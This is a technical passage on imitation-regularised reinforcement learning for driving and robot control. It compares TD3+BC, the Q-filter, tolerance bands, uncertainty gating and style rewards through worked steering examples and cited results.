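Fujimoto and Gu tested the method on 15 datasets from three simulated walking robots. Besides adding the cloning term, they changed TD3 only by rescaling each number in the state to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. TD3+BC's total score was 979, compared with 595 for cloning and 975 for Fisher-BRC, the best earlier method they tested. TD3+BC trained in 39 minutes, while Fisher-BRC took over two hours. These scores measure return, so they don't show how closely the robots kept to the recorded style of movement.

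The cloning term also pulls the policy towards bad actions in the data. When the recordings came from a two-legged runner taking random actions, TD3+BC scored 10, compared with 32 for Fisher-BRC. These scores are averages, and Fujimoto and Gu found that every offline method they examined, including their own, produced policies whose worst episodes fell far below their average.

Changing $\alpha$ from 2 to 3 made practically no difference, but performance fell on some tasks at 1 and at 4. *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations* (2022) reports that an extensive search over $\alpha$ for agents that learn from images gave no noticeable gain over the default of 2.5. For two-handed robot manipulation, however, *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports better results at 0.2, equivalent to an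 imitation weight of 5. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

### Early driving systems

Researchers had combined cloning with DDPG well before TD3+BC, including for driving. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithm with Expert Demonstrations and Supervised Loss* (2018), Liu, Wan and Li added expert data and a supervised actor loss to DDPG in Torcs to speed up exploration and make training more stable. They also adjusted the reward for stability, and reported that both exploration speed and stability improved.

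*A decision-making of autonomous driving method based on DDPG with pretraining*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, takes a similar approach, also in Torcs. The method first trains the actor on expert data and saves its weights, then uses expert data to guide both the actor and the critic during reinforcement learning. Imitation dominates early in training and the reward dominates later. This order suits exploration but not an incomplete reward.

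*Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning with MPC-PID Demonstration* (Wu, Kirchner and colleagues, 2025) puts the imitation term in the reward instead of the actor's loss. A DDPG agent steers a simulated car while a conventional controller runs alongside it and proposes its own steering angle. The reward includes a penalty of half the squared difference between the two angles. The critic can therefore learn that an action now will lead to larger differences later, which a term in the actor's loss cannot convey. But this requires an expert that can propose an action in every state the agent reaches, which a program can do but a set of recordings cannot.

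The best-documented early system had no lasting imitation term. *CIRL* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) trained an agent to drive through a town in the CARLA simulator using images from a forward-facing camera. A navigation program gave the agent commands to follow the lane, go straight, turn left or turn right, and the actor had a separate output branch for each.

Liang and colleagues first trained a policy to imitate 14 hours of recorded driving by minimizing squared errors in steering, acceleration and braking. They then initialized DDPG with its weights and ran it for 300,000 steps, or roughly 12 hours of driving. The reward increased with speed up to a limit that depended on the command. It subtracted 100 for hitting a car or pedestrian and for entering the pavement or the opposite lane, 50 for hitting anything else, and 15 to 20 for steering that didn't fit the command.

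The table compares CIRL with an imitation agent from CARLA's developers. The figures are percentages of trips that reached the destination in time.

| Task | Cloning, familiar conditions | CIRL, familiar conditions | Cloning, new town and weather | CIRL, new town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 95 | 98 | 80 | 98 |
| One turn | 89 | 97 | 48 | 82 |
| Longer route | 86 | 93 | 44 | 68 |
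| Longer route with moving obstacles | 83 | 82 | 42 | 62 |

Reinforcement learning helped most in the unfamiliar town, where the demonstrations were least useful. An agent that CARLA's developers trained by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps, without demonstrations, completed only 14% of the longer routes even in the familiar town. Liang and colleagues also tried keeping the expert's transitions in the replay buffer, but this made no noticeable difference when the actor started as a clone of the expert. An actor that had the expert's transitions but did not start as a clone still drove badly after several days of simulated driving.

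These results were impressive for camera-based driving in 2018. But a trip counted as successful if the car arrived within the time the route would take at 10 kilometres an hour, so the test doesn't show whether the agent still drove like the people in the recordings.

### Why a cloned actor forgets

Pretraining decides where the actor starts, but the objective decides where it ends up. In the steering example, a cloned actor starts at 0.2. Without an imitation loss, each gradient step changes the angle by

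$$a \leftarrow a + 2\eta\,(0.5-a).$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.05, each update moves the angle a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.5. The angle is about 0.40 after 10 updates and 0.498 after 50, by which point the expert's influence has practically vanished. With an imitation weight of 1, the angle settles at 0.35 whether it starts at 0.2 or 0.5.

The actor can also forget the expert's behaviour in states where the critic doesn't favour a different action. It uses the same weights in every state, so an update that suits one corner also changes the steering in others. An imitation loss corrects these side effects because it keeps training the actor on the expert's states. Without this loss, the actor can forget how the expert takes rarely visited corners.

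An experiment in *CIRL* gives some idea of how an incomplete reward affects performance. Liang and colleagues removed parts of the reward and retrained the agent for the one-turn task in the new town, under familiar weather. The agent completed 71% of trips with the full reward, 20% without the speed term, and 31% without the penalties for collisions and leaving the lane. The imitation agent from CARLA's developers, trained with the same network design and settings as CIRL's cloning stage, completed 59% on this task.

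Liang and colleagues conclude only that removing either part of the reward greatly lowers the success rate. But both figures are also far below the imitation agent's 59%, so training on the incomplete reward may have destroyed skills the actor had learned from people. The car presumably learned to stand still when speed earned no reward, although it had started as a clone of drivers who kept moving. The comparison is indirect because Liang and colleagues do not report their clone's success rate before DDPG training.

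CIRL's actor had a learning rate one hundredth of the critic's, and both rates fell to zero during training, which would have slowed forgetting. Stopping early could likewise keep more of the expert's style, but it makes the final behaviour depend on the length of training. Without an imitation penalty, longer training can end in the unlearning that Palenicek and colleagues observed.

### Recent uses

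*Expert-Guided Online Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Sample-Efficient Control of Dynamical Systems* (Manna, Naha and Adib Yaghmaie, 2025) trains the critic only on the agent's own data. As in the listing above, the actor's performance term uses only the agent's data, and its imitation term uses only the expert's. Both terms guide the actor from its first update, and the actor isn't pretrained to imitate the expert.

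The experiments measured how many gradient steps each method took to reach the expert's level, averaged over five training runs. On Hopper, a task with a simulated one-legged robot, this took about 200,000 steps with the imitation term and 700,000 without it. On three versions of a pendulum-balancing task, the imitation term roughly halved the number of steps. The gain was smaller when the demonstrations were worse.

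For linear systems with quadratic costs, they also prove how much performance imitation can cost. Let $K^*$ be the controller with the lowest cost $J$, and let $K_\alpha$ be the best controller for the combined objective, which adds $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}$ times the average squared distance $\mathcal{R}$ from the expert. Then

$$0 \le J(K_\alpha) - J(K^*) \le \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mathcal{R}(K^*).$$

The imitation term reduces performance only slightly if the optimal controller acts much like the expert. Every controller during training also provably keeps the system stable if the imitation weight is large enough, the gradient steps are small enough, and some other conditions hold. The result assumes exact gradients, so it doesn't cover a critic that is still learning.

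Throughout, the cost function as written defines good performance, and departures from it count as a loss. For someone whose reward is incomplete, the same inequality limits how much reward they give up to keep the expert's style.

A much larger system applies the cloning term to PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that trains a stochastic actor on fresh experience and limits how far each update can change the probability of an action. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DONIC*, trained a single policy to control two simulated robot hands. It receives a recorded motion of two human hands and an object, and has to reproduce the object's motion by handling it. The actor's loss is

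$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + 50\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\mu(o)-a\big\|^2 ,$$

where $o$ is an observation from the demonstrations, $a$ is the demonstrated action, and $\mu(o)$ is the average of the policy's action distribution. Each update draws 4,096 demonstration pairs alongside 16,384 of the agent's own transitions.

Even with a weight of 50, the supervised term can be small. If each of the policy's 52 outputs is off by 0.01, the squared distance is 0.0052, which adds 0.26 to the loss. PPO also uses the *advantage* instead of the Q-value. The advantage estimates how much better an action turned out than the critic expected in that state, and DONIC normalises it. A constant bonus at every step therefore largely cancels out, which avoids the problem with TD3+BC's average.

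Recordings of human motion contain no robot actions to clone, so Sun and colleagues trained separate controllers, each on one recorded motion, and used their successful runs as demonstrations. They included a run only if it succeeded again on replay. When the shared policy later succeeded at a motion, its run could also become a demonstration.

DONIC succeeded 86.8% of the time on 53 new motions with familiar objects, compared with 9.4% for the better of two earlier methods that Sun and colleagues adapted to two hands. On 164 motions with new objects, it succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the better earlier method. No reported experiment removes the cloning term, so how much it contributed to the gain is unknown.

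DONIC's movements resemble a person's because the reward includes agreement with the recorded wrist and finger positions, not because of the cloning term. Sun and colleagues use cloning to solve an exploration problem, since it supplies successful actions that the shared policy might struggle to discover.

### When the average is worse than either choice

The main objection to a combined loss is that a compromise between two good actions can be a bad one. Suppose a racing driver brakes early and takes a wide line, while the written reward is higher for braking late and taking a tight line. An agent that brakes halfway between the two points may arrive too fast for the wide line and too slowly to gain anything from the tight one.

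An accurate critic offers some protection, because its estimate should be low for a combination that fails. But the actor only follows the local slope of that estimate, which may be inaccurate between the two styles if the agent has rarely driven that way.

The squared loss can also cause trouble before the critic comes into it. Imagine a traffic cone directly ahead. In half of the recordings the expert passes it on the left by steering at −0.4, and in the other half on the right by steering at 0.4. For a deterministic actor, the average imitation loss is

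$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+0.4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-0.4)^2 = a^2 + 0.16,$$

which is smallest at $a = 0$, straight into the cone.

If we add a critic that gives equal estimates to every angle of at least 0.2 in either direction, and a much lower one to the angles that hit the cone, the best compromise is to steer at exactly 0.2 on one side. The agent then misses the cone by the smallest possible margin, although the expert left plenty of room every time. Raising $\lambda$ pulls the agent more strongly towards the cone, and a large enough weight would outweigh the critic's lower estimates and make the agent hit it.

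A stochastic policy solves this only if its steering distribution can have two separate peaks. A single bell curve fitted to these recordings would be centred on zero.

Manna and colleagues use a *flow policy*, which can do this. It turns a random number into an action through a series of small steps. To train it, they connect each random starting point $a^0$ to a recorded action $a^1$ by a straight line, and fit a network $v$ to the direction of travel at a random point $a^t$ along the line, by minimising

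$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(t,s,a^t)-(a^1-a^0)\big\|^2, \qquad a^t=(1-t)a^0+t\,a^1 .$$

After training, some random numbers lead to a left turn and others to a right turn. Manna and colleagues then freeze this policy. The imitation loss compares the actor's output for each random number with the frozen policy's output for the same number. Each comparison has a single target, so the loss no longer averages left and right. Their tests used trained policies as experts on fairly simple tasks, so it is unclear how well this works with the varied habits of a human driver. If the agent draws a new random number at every step, it could also start to pass on the left and then switch to the right.

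With a flow policy, the actor's output is still a compromise between the expert and the critic. If the supervised loss alone would map a random number to 0.2, and the critic's value is highest at 0.5, training on both gives an action somewhere in between.

Another approach is to compare whole distributions of actions. If $\pi_E$ is the expert's distribution, the policy that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)$ is

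$$\pi(a|s) \propto \pi_E(a|s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another. Because the formula multiplies the two factors, an action that the expert never takes has a probability of zero even if the critic's estimate for it is high. At the cone, the policy would choose between the expert's two routes. If the critic's estimate is 1 point higher for passing on the left and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the policy goes left about 88% of the time.

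If the expert's steering has a single peak, following a bell curve around 0.2 with variance $v$, the new policy is again a compromise. Its peak is at the same angle as in the steering example, but with $\lambda/(2v)$ in place of $\lambda$, so the effective weight depends on how consistent the expert is. With $\lambda = 0.08$, the peak is at 0.26 if the expert's steering has a standard deviation of 0.1, and at 0.35 if the standard deviation is 0.2. The agent therefore stays closer to the expert where the expert is more consistent. That is reasonable if consistency reflects a strong preference, but an expert's steering may also vary because a corner is difficult, and there the agent would depart further from the expert for no good reason.

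## Deciding when the agent may depart from the expert's action

In *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026) trained agents to drive like professional racing drivers. They point out that drivers vary naturally and adapt to disturbances and changes in the car, so there is a distribution of valid laps. Requiring an agent to match one of those laps exactly would hold it to a stricter standard than the driver.

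The squared imitation loss copes with this variation better than one might expect. If the expert took the actions $a_1,\dots,a_M$ in practically the same state, with average $\bar a$, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}(a-a_j)^2 = (a-\bar a)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_j (a_j-\bar a)^2 .$$

The last term doesn't depend on the agent's action $a$, so minimizing the loss moves the agent towards the expert's average action. But the loss penalizes errors of the same size equally, however much the expert's own actions vary. A steering error of 0.05 gets the same penalty on a straight, where the driver's steering might vary by 0.01 between laps, as in a corner, where it might vary by 0.1.

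An *action-similarity threshold*, written $\delta$, is a distance from the expert's action within which the agent's action counts as similar enough.

### A tolerance band or a switch

There are two ways to build a threshold into the actor's loss, and they behave quite differently. Let $d$ be the distance between the agent's action and the expert's. A *tolerance band* penalises only the part of the distance that exceeds the threshold:

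$$\lambda\,\max(0,\; d-\delta)^2 .$$

A *switch* charges nothing inside the threshold and the full squared distance outside it:

$$\lambda\, d^2 \;\text{ if } d>\delta, \qquad 0 \;\text{ otherwise.}$$

In the steering example, the critic's estimate is $-(a-0.5)^2$ and the expert steers 0.2. A threshold of 0.1 lets the agent steer anywhere up to 0.3 without a penalty. With the tolerance band, the agent maximises $-(a-0.5)^2-\lambda(a-0.3)^2$ once it is beyond 0.3, and settles at

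$$a=\frac{0.5+0.3\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With the threshold, the agent steers at 0.40 when the imitation weight is 1 and at 0.34 when the weight is 4. Without the threshold, it would steer at 0.35 and 0.26. When the threshold is in place, raising the weight moves the agent towards 0.3, the edge of the band, but never closer to the expert than that.

With the switch and a weight of 1, the agent settles at 0.35, the same angle as without a threshold, because 0.35 lies outside the band, where the full loss applies. With a weight of 4, the full loss would balance the critic at 0.26, but that angle is inside the band, where the loss is off. The critic pushes the angle up out of the band, the loss turns on and pushes it back, and the angle oscillates around 0.30. With a step size of 0.05, it ends up alternating between about 0.28 and 0.30. Any weight above 2 causes this oscillation, which would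 also disturb the agent's steering elsewhere on the track through the shared network parameters.

At the lower weight, the switch also has a better solution that gradient steps don't find. The combined objective is $-0.0225-0.0225=-0.045$ at 0.35, but rises to $-0.04$ at 0.30, just inside the band. Gradient steps miss this improvement because the penalty jumps at the edge of the band, and the gradient doesn't reflect the jump. The tolerance band's penalty rises smoothly from zero, so it suits gradient training better.

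Under both rules, the critic can push the agent's action to the edge of the tolerated range or past it. If the expert's steering varies between 0.1 and 0.3 and averages 0.2, and the critic's slope favors larger values on every lap, the agent steers at 0.3 or more every time. An observer might accept any one of those actions as the expert's, but not their average. Where the critic's estimate is flat, the plain loss makes the agent match the expert exactly, while the band lets it end up anywhere inside. Keeping a small squared penalty within the band and adding the larger one outside it would restore the pull toward the expert's action.

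### Measuring the distance

For the Lexus agent's steering and pedal, the simplest distance between two actions is Euclidean. With a threshold of 0.1, an actor that misses the expert's steering by 0.03 and pedal position by 0.20 fails because of the pedal, while an actor that matches the pedal exactly but misses the steering by 0.09 passes. That steering error is about 12% of the largest steering angle the professional used and would be a serious mistake on a fast straight.

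Dividing each difference by the expert's usual variation in that control gives a fairer comparison:

$$d^2=\sum_k\left(\frac{\mu_k(s)-a_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the expert's control $k$ in similar states. If the expert's steering typically varies by 0.01 and the pedal by 0.10, the first actor's steering is off by three standard deviations and its pedal by two. The steering is now the larger error, and the threshold is a number of standard deviations that applies to both controls.

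Different control values can also have the same effect. For the Lexus, pedal values of 0.5 and 0.9 both mean full throttle but lie 0.4 apart, so an engineer should cap the pedal at 0.5 before measuring the distance between actions. Scaling every control to the same range solves neither problem. *Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Exploration for Task Automation of Surgical Robot* (2023), which introduces a DDPG method called DEX, scales actions to lie between −1 and 1 and uses the Euclidean distance for every task.

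It also matters which of the expert's actions the agent is compared with. A faster agent reaches a corner earlier than the expert did, so a comparison at equal times would compare its braking with the expert's full throttle. On a race track, comparing at equal positions mostly solves this. *Adaptive action supervision in reinforcement learning from real-world multi-agent demonstrations* (Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2023) studies chases and football, where there is no track position to match. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two sequences to minimise the total distance between them while keeping events in order. The agent's action at each moment is then compared with the expert's action at the aligned moment. The agents in the paper chose from a fixed list of actions, but the alignment uses only the states, so it could also work for continuous controls such as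 steering and pedals.

Similarity can also be measured over a whole drive. Ju and colleagues credit Wang and Liaw (2014), in *Driving Style Imitation in Simulated Car Racing Using Style Evaluators*, with an action-similarity evaluator that measures how alike two driving records are in style, even if they come from different tracks. Wang and Liaw used it to evolve the settings of a rule-based controller in TORCS, so that computer opponents would drive competitively and show some traits of a particular player. Unlike a threshold in the actor's loss, which must be applied to a single action, their evaluator scores complete records.

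### Setting the band from the expert's spread

A fixed threshold for the whole lap would be too loose on the straights or too tight in the corners. The natural alternative is to let it follow the expert's own variation:

$$\delta(s)=c\,\sigma_E(s),$$

where $\sigma_E(s)$ is the standard deviation of the expert's action in states like $s$. If the variation follows a bell curve, $c=2$ covers about 95% of what the expert does.

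Comparing the laps at one point on the track tends to overstate $\sigma_E$, because some of the variation in the driver's actions is a reaction to different states. A driver who enters a corner a metre too wide has to steer more, which doesn't show that the driver tolerates more steering. Training a clone on some of the laps and measuring how far its actions are from the expert's on the others gives a better estimate, though the clone's own errors inflate it somewhat. With only the twelve human laps of the fastest Lexus, a standard deviation measured at a single point is typically off by about a fifth, so it makes sense to pool neighbouring points.

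Braking zones need separate treatment. Suppose the driver sometimes brakes 105 metres before a corner and sometimes 100. At 102 metres, half the laps have the pedal at 0.5 (full throttle) and the other half at −1 (the hardest braking). The average is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so a band of one standard deviation covers the whole range between them. That is a reasonable tolerance for when to brake, but it also allows the agent to brake gently, which this driver never does at that point. Placing a band around each recorded action, and comparing the agent only with the nearest one, would rule out gentle braking.

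Ju and colleagues instead account for the variation by giving the policy a reference lap as an input, so it learns to drive differently for different references. The policy can then reproduce the range of the expert's laps without treating everything between them as equally acceptable.

### How the Q-filter works

All these thresholds depend on how far the agent is from the expert. The best-known rule in DDPG ignores that distance and compares the critic's estimates instead. Nair and colleagues introduced it as the *Q-filter*, and it multiplies each demonstration's loss by an indicator:

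$$L_{BC}=\sum_{i=1}^{N_D}\big\|\mu(s_i)-a_i\big\|^2\;\mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\mu(s_i))\,\big].$$

Here $N_D$ is the number of demonstration transitions in the batch. The indicator is 1 if the critic assigns a higher value to the expert's action than to the actor's, and 0 otherwise.

Nair and colleagues weighted the filtered imitation loss heavily. Each update used 1,024 of the agent's transitions and 128 of the expert's. They multiplied the DDPG gradient by 0.001 and divided the summed imitation loss by 128, which weights the average imitation loss 1,000 times as heavily as the DDPG objective. With their all-or-nothing stacking reward, no return could exceed 50. The actor therefore nearly clones the expert wherever the filter keeps the imitation loss and follows plain DDPG elsewhere.

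On a simulated robot arm with 100 demonstrations, the method learned to push a block to a target about four times as fast as the same algorithm without demonstrations. It also learned to lift a block to a point in the air, which the algorithm without demonstrations never did. With the all-or-nothing reward, its success rate was 99% for stacking three blocks but 1% for four. Starting some training episodes partway through a demonstration raised the four-block rate to 54%. With a reward for each correctly placed block and no such starts, the success rate was 91% for four blocks and 49% for five.

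Other experiments removed one component at a time. Without the imitation loss, the agent took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never completed the longer tasks. With four blocks, it placed one more block and then stopped, because continuing risked knocking over blocks that were already earning reward. Removing only the filter also slowed learning to stack three blocks. On the longer tasks, the filter gave mixed results. Nair and colleagues suggest that the reward for each block made the agent less dependent on the demonstrations, so flaws in them did less harm. The evidence for those tasks is thin, with two training runs per method for four and five blocks and one for six.

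### Why the Q-filter discards the expert's preferences

In the steering example, the critic's estimate for the expert's angle of 0.2 is −0.09, and every angle between 0.2 and 0.8 scores higher. An agent that starts as a clone of the expert therefore has no imitation loss from the first update and moves to 0.5. If an agent starts at −0.1, the loss helps it reach 0.2, and it then continues to 0.5.

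| Rule | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, no threshold | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Tolerance band of 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Switch at 0.1 | 0.35 | flickers around 0.30 |
| Q-filter | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The imitation weight doesn't affect the final policy if the actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimated value. The expert's action can't have a higher estimate than that, so the filter removes the imitation loss. Filtered imitation can still change how quickly the actor learns to choose that action. It can also move an actor off a mediocre action it is stuck on when the expert's is better, which an agent needs when rewards are hard to find.

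To see when the filter is right, let $G(s,a)$ be the expected discounted sum of $g$, the part of the expert's preferences that the reward omits. Counting everything the expert wants, the expert's action $a_E$ is better than the agent's action $a$ when $Q(s,a_E)+G(s,a_E)$ exceeds $Q(s,a)+G(s,a)$. The filter wrongly discards it whenever

$$0\le Q(s,a)-Q(s,a_E) < G(s,a_E)-G(s,a).$$

In words, the agent's action earns more reward, but the expert would give up that much reward to have the task done their way. An incomplete reward needs demonstrations in these cases. When the critic already assigns a higher value to the expert's action, the agent could learn that action from the reward.

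If the reward is complete, $G$ is zero and the filter makes no such mistakes. Nair and colleagues object that an unfiltered loss always ties the actor to the demonstrations and stops it from improving much beyond them. The objection is fair when the demonstrator is merely clumsy. Nair and colleagues' demonstrators occasionally dropped blocks, and there is no reason to copy that. But a racing driver may brake early by preference or by mistake, and the filter does not distinguish the two because both earn less reward.

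A person can sometimes identify the expert's mistakes before training. Nair and colleagues rejected more than half of their stacking demonstrations because the demonstrator had knocked over the tower when letting go of a block. An engineer could ask the driver which laps contained mistakes and imitate only the others, without a filter.

Even with a complete reward, critic error can cause the filter to turn off the imitation loss, because the actor drifts towards actions that the critic overrates.

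### A margin on the critic's estimate

A more cautious filter would drop the imitation loss only when the agent's action looks clearly better. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) uses such a filter with DDPG. It keeps the loss as long as

$$Q(s,a_E) > Q(s,\mu(s)) - \epsilon\,\big|Q(s,\mu(s))\big| ,$$

where $\epsilon\ge 0$ sets the margin, and $\epsilon=0$ gives the original Q-filter.

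The margin is a fraction of the critic's estimate, so adding a constant to the reward changes it. In the steering example with $\epsilon=0.1$, the imitation loss switches off once the agent steers at about 0.214, and with an imitation weight of 1 or 4, the agent continues past that point to 0.5. If a constant bonus in the reward adds 480 to every estimate, the margin becomes about 48. This is far larger than any difference in the estimates between steering angles, so the loss never switches off. With a weight of 1, the agent then settles at 0.35.

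A fixed margin in units of return would avoid this. For example, the agent's action might have to be better than the expert's by at least 5 metres of progress. But to choose that margin, the engineer would have to decide how much progress the expert's way of driving is worth, which again requires the difficult step of setting a value on the missing preferences. And once the agent's advantage passes the margin, the expert has no influence in that state.

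### Gating by return

Fenjiro and Benbrahim (2019), in *Optimal Combination of Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Self-driving Cars*, compare whole drives instead of single actions. Their method, OCIRL, builds on A2C, an actor-critic algorithm that learns from the policy's current experience. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the expert's demonstrations and make two copies, an explorer and a reference.
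2. Let both drive in identical copies of the simulator, and continue training only the explorer.
3. At regular intervals, compare their total rewards. If $|R_{\text{explorer}}-R_{\text{reference}}|<\beta$, replace the reference with the explorer.
4. At the end, keep the reference.

The margin $\beta$ is set by experiment. The aim is to stop exploration from ruining what the agent learned from the expert. Fenjiro and Benbrahim report better results than cloning and A2C in a simple racing game and in CARLA.

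They want the reference to change only when the explorer does as well or better, but the condition as printed also rejects an explorer that does much better. Suppose the reference earns 1,000 and $\beta$ is 50. Explorers that earn 940 and 1,100 fail, and one that earns 960 passes. Once that explorer becomes the reference, one that earns 920 could replace it. Repeated small declines can therefore take the agent well below the expert's level. Fenjiro and Benbrahim reduce this risk by limiting the size of each update more tightly when $\beta$ is large.

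The upper limit can catch a sudden jump above the expert's return, which can be a sign that the agent has found a loophole in the incomplete reward, but it can miss a gradual rise because the reference can also climb in small steps. More fundamentally, the test treats two drives with the same return alike, however different their styles. In the racing game, the reward depends on the car's heading and its distance from the lane centre, so much of what an expert cares about doesn't affect the comparison. The imitation loss applies only before the agent starts to practise, so nothing else keeps the explorer to the expert's style.

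### Gating by uncertainty about the expert

Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, loosen imitation where the expert's action is hard to predict. They train five networks on the same demonstrations, each with a different random start. Network $i$ predicts an average action $\hat\mu_i(s)$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_i^2(s)$. The combined variance is

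$$\sigma_E^2(s)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_i\hat\sigma_i^2(s)+\left[\frac{1}{5}\sum_i\hat\mu_i^2(s)-\mu_E^2(s)\right],$$

where $\mu_E(s)$ is the average of the five predicted actions. The first term is the expert's own variation. The bracket measures how much the networks disagree, which they tend to do in states that the recordings don't cover.

The agent, a version of SAC, receives a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between its policy and this estimate of the expert's. As with the bell curve in the steering example, the pull toward the expert weakens as the expert's variance grows, and it does so gradually, not abruptly as with a switch. Doubling the standard deviation cuts the pull to a quarter. Huang and colleagues also add 0.1 to the standard deviation everywhere, which keeps the pull from becoming extreme where the expert is very consistent.

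They tested this in a simulator on a roundabout and on an unprotected left turn through heavy traffic. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. The agent set a target speed and chose when to change lanes. For the left turn, one person recorded 40 demonstrations in each of two styles. In the aggressive style the car nudged its way into the junction, and in the conservative style it stopped and waited for a gap.

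| Method | Success, aggressive | Time, aggressive | Success, conservative | Time, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 72% | 14.9 s | 70% | 20.0 s |
| Huang and colleagues | 96% | 14.3 s | 96% | 19.6 s |

SAC without demonstrations succeeded in 78% of the tests and took only 11.8 seconds, but its acceleration was more volatile. Its reward included a small bonus for speed because it learned too poorly without one. With demonstrations, the agent became far more reliable than the clone and kept the timing of whichever style it had learned from, even though the reward favored arriving sooner. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ten steps a second, arriving 5.4 seconds later reduces the goal's discounted value at the start of the drive by about 40%. This is fairly good evidence that a gate that doesn't use the critic can preserve a driving style that lowers reward. However, timing is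 a coarse measure of style, and the recordings included only successful drives, so the agent did not beat the person on success.

Letting the uncertainty vary between states also helped. On the roundabout, the success rate was 66% with a standard deviation of 0.2 everywhere, which is much like a fixed threshold. It was 72% with a single network that predicted the expert's variation, and 84% with all five networks. Each figure comes from 50 test drives, so the difference between 66% and 84% is nine drives.

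The combined variance doesn't distinguish an expert who is indifferent from one whose preference is unknown. In an emergency that nobody recorded, the driver may have strong views about what the car should do, but the five networks will disagree, which weakens the penalty and gives the written reward more influence over the agent's action. More recordings reduce this problem. The agent's success rate on the left turn was 96% with 40 conservative demonstrations and 70% with 10.

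### Gating by state similarity

Another option is to ask first whether the expert was ever in a similar situation. DEX looks up the five recorded states nearest to the agent's current state and takes a weighted average of the expert's actions there, $a^{E}$. The actor then maximises

$$Q(s,a)-\alpha\,d(a,a^{E}),$$

as *Optimal Policy Sparsification and Low Rank Decomposition for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out. The weight $\alpha$ is 5 in all the surgical tasks. This extends imitation to states that the agent reaches by itself, but there are always five nearest states, however far away they are. A car that is sliding sideways across the grass would get advice from laps on which the expert was driving normally.

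In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) add a distance cut-off. Their algorithm, DIIQN, discards any neighbour further away than a threshold $\tau_{\text{similar}}$ and picks one of the rest at random. Picking one avoids averaging a left turn and a right turn into an action that causes a collision. If no neighbour is left, DIIQN skips the expert's guidance for that step. They recommend scaling the state first so that the threshold can be a percentage.

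DIIQN learns from recordings that contain only the expert's states. It infers the expert's actions by finding which of the agent's own actions led to the most similar change of state. It extends DQN, a value-learning algorithm that chooses from a fixed list of actions, so it would need changes before it could steer a car like the Lexus.

Passing the state threshold does not guarantee that the expert has much influence, because DIIQN then compares Q-values. The expert's share of the training loss is

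$$\Phi=\min\Big(w\,S\big(\beta\,[Q(s_e,a_e)-Q(s_e,a)]\big),\;c\Big),$$

where $s_e$ and $a_e$ are the expert's state and inferred action, and $a$ is the agent's action. The function $S$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with $S(0)=0.5$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply it responds. The factor $w$ rises towards 1 as the critic trains on states in that area, and $c$ reflects how reliably the algorithm inferred the action. If $\beta$ is 1 and the agent's action scores 3 points higher than the expert's, the expert's share is below 5%. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis designed this so that the agent could surpass a poor expert, and report returns up to 130% higher than DQN's. With an incomplete reward, it would discard preferences much as the Q-filter does.

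A gate based only on the state would not depend on the critic, but the agent could avoid the imitation loss by driving in a way the expert never would. If the agent enters a corner much faster than the expert ever did, no recorded state is close enough to its own, and the loss disappears for the rest of the corner. Preventing this requires a signal that also counts leaving the expert's states as a departure.

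## Rewarding the expert's path when matching actions is not enough

An imitation loss compares actions only in states that the expert recorded, so it has no effect once the agent drives the car into other states. A *style reward* scores the states the agent reaches in its own driving. If this reward penalizes distance from the expert's line, the agent loses reward for as long as it stays off that line.

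### The same actions on a different line

On a straight, suppose the driver always keeps to one line, and let $y$ be the car's distance from it in metres. The written reward is highest on another line, 3 metres to one side. Training could produce an actor that moves the car sideways at each step by

$$0.1\,y\left(1-\frac{y}{3}\right)$$

metres. On the driver's line, $y$ is zero and the actor holds the car straight, just as the driver did, so the imitation loss is zero. But if a bump moves the car a centimetre towards the other line, the deviation grows by about 10% per step. At ten steps a second, the car is 1.5 metres away after about six seconds, and it then settles on the higher-scoring line. The actor matches the driver's action in every recorded state and still drives somewhere else.

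A cloned policy can drift in the same way by accident, but practice can correct it. Here practice strengthens the drift, because the critic learns that the other line earns more reward. As with cloning, more demonstration laps of the same precise driving would add little.

Subosits and colleagues used the simulated Lexus to measure two kinds of similarity between the agent and the driver. They call agreement between their actions in recorded states *open-loop similarity*, and agreement between their paths when the agent controls the car *closed-loop similarity*.

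### Toyota's racing experiment

The simulator, which Toyota's engineers also use to prepare for real races, computes the car's motion 2,000 times a second. A professional drove four versions of the car in a motion simulator he knew well. One was the baseline, and the others differed from it in grip. The second had less front grip, which makes a car run wide (understeer), the third had less rear grip, which makes the back slide out (oversteer), and the fourth had more grip at both ends. Subosits and colleagues ran each training method with four random seeds.

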